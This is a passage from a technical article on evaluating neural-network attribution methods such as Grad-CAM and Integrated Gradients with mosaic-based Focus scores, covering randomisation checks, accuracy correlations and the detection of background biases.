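Randomising the network's parameters lowered Grad-CAM's mean Focus on cats and dogs from 0.94 to 0.49, and Integrated Gradients' mean accuracy score on text from 0.91 to 0.51.

These results show that the high scores did not come from the inputs alone. If Grad-CAM had marked the cats only because they were in the centre or had more contrast, it would probably have marked them when applied to the random network too.

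But the check can't explain a low score. A random network should find no more evidence for "cat" in cats than in dogs, so q is about 0.5. The formula gives a Focus of 0.5 for every value of m, so a perfect method would score the same as a useless one.

#### Accuracy and Focus

Arias-Duart and colleagues observe that Focus tends to be higher and to vary less from mosaic to mosaic when the network is more accurate. On the indoor scenes, AlexNet classified 58% of images correctly and had a mean Focus of 0.81 with Grad-CAM, while ResNet-18 classified 76% correctly and had a mean Focus of 0.92. A low score may therefore be due to a network that is bad at its task.

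Across the published means for all twelve networks, accuracy and Focus correlate at 0.83 for Grad-CAM but −0.18 for Integrated Gradients. The formula predicts this kind of difference. If better networks have a higher q, Focus will rise clearly for a method with a high m and hardly at all for one with an m near zero.

The correlation is only a rough guide, because the datasets differ in difficulty. Random guessing would be right for half of the cats and dogs but only one in 1,000 ImageNet images. Within a dataset, accuracy doesn't always predict Focus either. On ImageNet, VGG16 was more accurate than ResNet-18 (64% vs. 61%) but had a lower Focus (0.84 vs. 0.88). The same happened on cats and dogs. Arias-Duart and colleagues conclude that some architectures produce more precise explanations than others, though the mosaic itself may also suit some architectures better.

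#### Using only correctly classified inputs

Mariotti and colleagues left out misclassified sentences, which made their scores higher and more consistent. This filter helps exclude cases of missing evidence.

A confidence threshold is much less effective against shared evidence, because confidence depends on the differences between logits, whereas Grad-CAM explains one logit at a time. Suppose a network gives an iguana photograph a logit of 5 for "iguana" and 4 for "peacock". It classifies the photograph correctly despite strong evidence for "peacock". Rao and colleagues require a confidence of 0.99, which means that the correct class must lead every other class by at least ln 99, or about 4.6. This photograph would fail, but one with logits of 9 for "iguana" and 4 for "peacock" could still pass, although its "peacock" logit is just as high.

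A network can also classify an image correctly for the wrong reason. The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow would correctly classify a photograph of a wolf in the snow, so the photograph would pass the filter.

The filter therefore makes sense for comparing attribution methods but not for finding biases, because the misclassified images are often the ones that would reveal those biases. A tester who wants to do both should calculate the scores with and without the filter.

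### Are mosaics really like the training data?

Arias-Duart and colleagues claim that only the borders of a mosaic look unlike the training data. This is fair for the early layers, which respond to small areas, but it isn't true for the whole network, which receives a much larger image than usual, with objects that rarely appear together.

The problem is clearest in VGG16. A normal photograph produces a final feature map of 7 × 7 cells, and a mosaic produces one of 14 × 14, which the network reduces to 7 × 7 by averaging blocks of 2 × 2 cells. Because each photograph is an odd number of cells wide (seven), the middle blocks contain cells from two or more photographs. These blocks fill one whole row and one whole column of the reduced map, or 13 of its 49 positions. In training, a cat's features could fill the whole map, but in a mosaic they are squeezed into a corner. This matters because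 the next layer's weights differ from position to position.

ResNet-18 has no such layer, so its class score for a mosaic is roughly the average of its scores for the four photographs. This may partly explain why ResNet-18 has a higher Focus than VGG16 even where it is less accurate. If so, part of the difference comes from the test rather than the quality of the explanations. A tester could check this by running VGG16 on each photograph separately and comparing the attributions with those in the mosaic.

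In text, the mixing begins much earlier, because in a language model like DistilBERT every word can influence the representation of every other word. Mariotti and colleagues' stability score of about 0.9 isn't enough to determine how much this matters, because they measured it on repeated copies of one sentence, which never contradict each other the way a positive and a negative review do.

The score also compares only how the words rank by attribution. Suppose three words receive 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2 in one copy of a sentence, and 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in another. The ranking is the same, so the agreement is perfect, but the two copies would fill the confusion matrix differently because only the first has a negative attribution.

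The most direct test would compare the attributions for each sentence when it appears alone, beside a sentence of the same class, and beside one of another class. Any change in the attributions would show how much the mosaic itself contributes to the result. Giving each part its own classification head, as Rao and colleagues did for images, prevents the parts from interacting but changes the model under test.

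Mosaics still have an advantage over some tests that mask the input. Domeniconi and colleagues tested Average Drop, which multiplies an image by its attribution map and measures how far the network's confidence falls. They used a meaningless map with every pixel set to 0.5, except one set to 0 and one set to 1. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, its scores were comparable to those of real attribution methods, because the dimmed image still showed the whole object. In a mosaic with two target photographs, this map would have a Focus of almost exactly 0.5.

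### High scores from a background that only one class has

Conversely, a network that has learned the wrong thing can get a high score. In the example, the network that separated indoor from outdoor scenes would have a Focus of 0.91 if all the cats were indoors and all the dogs outdoors. The attribution method would deserve this score because its map would be faithful, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network recognises cats.

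A mosaic can reveal such a bias only if the bias leads to attribution on a photograph of another class. Google PAIR, Google's research group on people and AI, describes a similar case, a classifier trained on data in which every cat photograph had a watermark. In a mosaic of watermarked cats and dogs without watermarks, attribution to the watermarks would count as correct.

A few counterexamples may lower the average only slightly. Suppose all the cats and 5% of the dogs are indoors. About 10% of mosaics contain at least one indoor dog. Focus falls to 20/31, or 0.65, in a mosaic with one indoor dog, but the mean over all mosaics falls only from 0.91 to 0.88. The bias search would do better here, because it shows the reviewer the lowest-scoring mosaics. If there are no indoor dogs, even the search will find nothing.

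*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) reports a similar difficulty for another way of detecting biases, tested on images of coloured digits. The method still worked when the test data had the same bias as the model, but its results were less certain because the errors that expose a bias, such as a wrong prediction triggered by a misleading colour, were rarer. Test images usually come from the same source as the training images and so have the same biases.

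One solution is to add the suspected background on purpose and look at the network's output without using an attribution method. For *Assessing Biases through Visual Contexts*, Arias-Duart and colleagues generated pictures of benches, fire hydrants, planes and mugs. They coloured every object green so that colour wouldn't reveal the class. An AlexNet trained on objects in their typical surroundings had an accuracy of 100% on similar test pictures, 70% on simple sketches without a background, and 65% on the original objects against white.

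They then placed each object beside a picture of the typical surroundings of another class. When a bench had a clear blue sky next to it, the network scored "plane" higher than "bench" in 44 of 125 mosaics. This test used no attribution method, so the errors can't come from one. The mosaic could still have confused the network for other reasons, and it would help to know how often a neutral picture beside the bench has the same effect. The test also requires someone to guess which backgrounds might matter, whereas the search with Focus can turn up biases nobody suspected.

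Domeniconi and colleagues remove the problem from the training data. They draw filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, using the same range of backgrounds for every class. The background therefore can't help predict the class, so they count any attribution to it as an error. They argue that this rule can't be applied to ImageNet, where some birds appear only among trees and a network may well use the trees to recognize them.

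The four networks reached a test accuracy of about 99%, which is good evidence that they used the shapes. The rule may still be too strict for the empty shapes, because a network has to use the inside of a circle to detect that it is empty. Attribution there could be faithful even though the inside shows only background.
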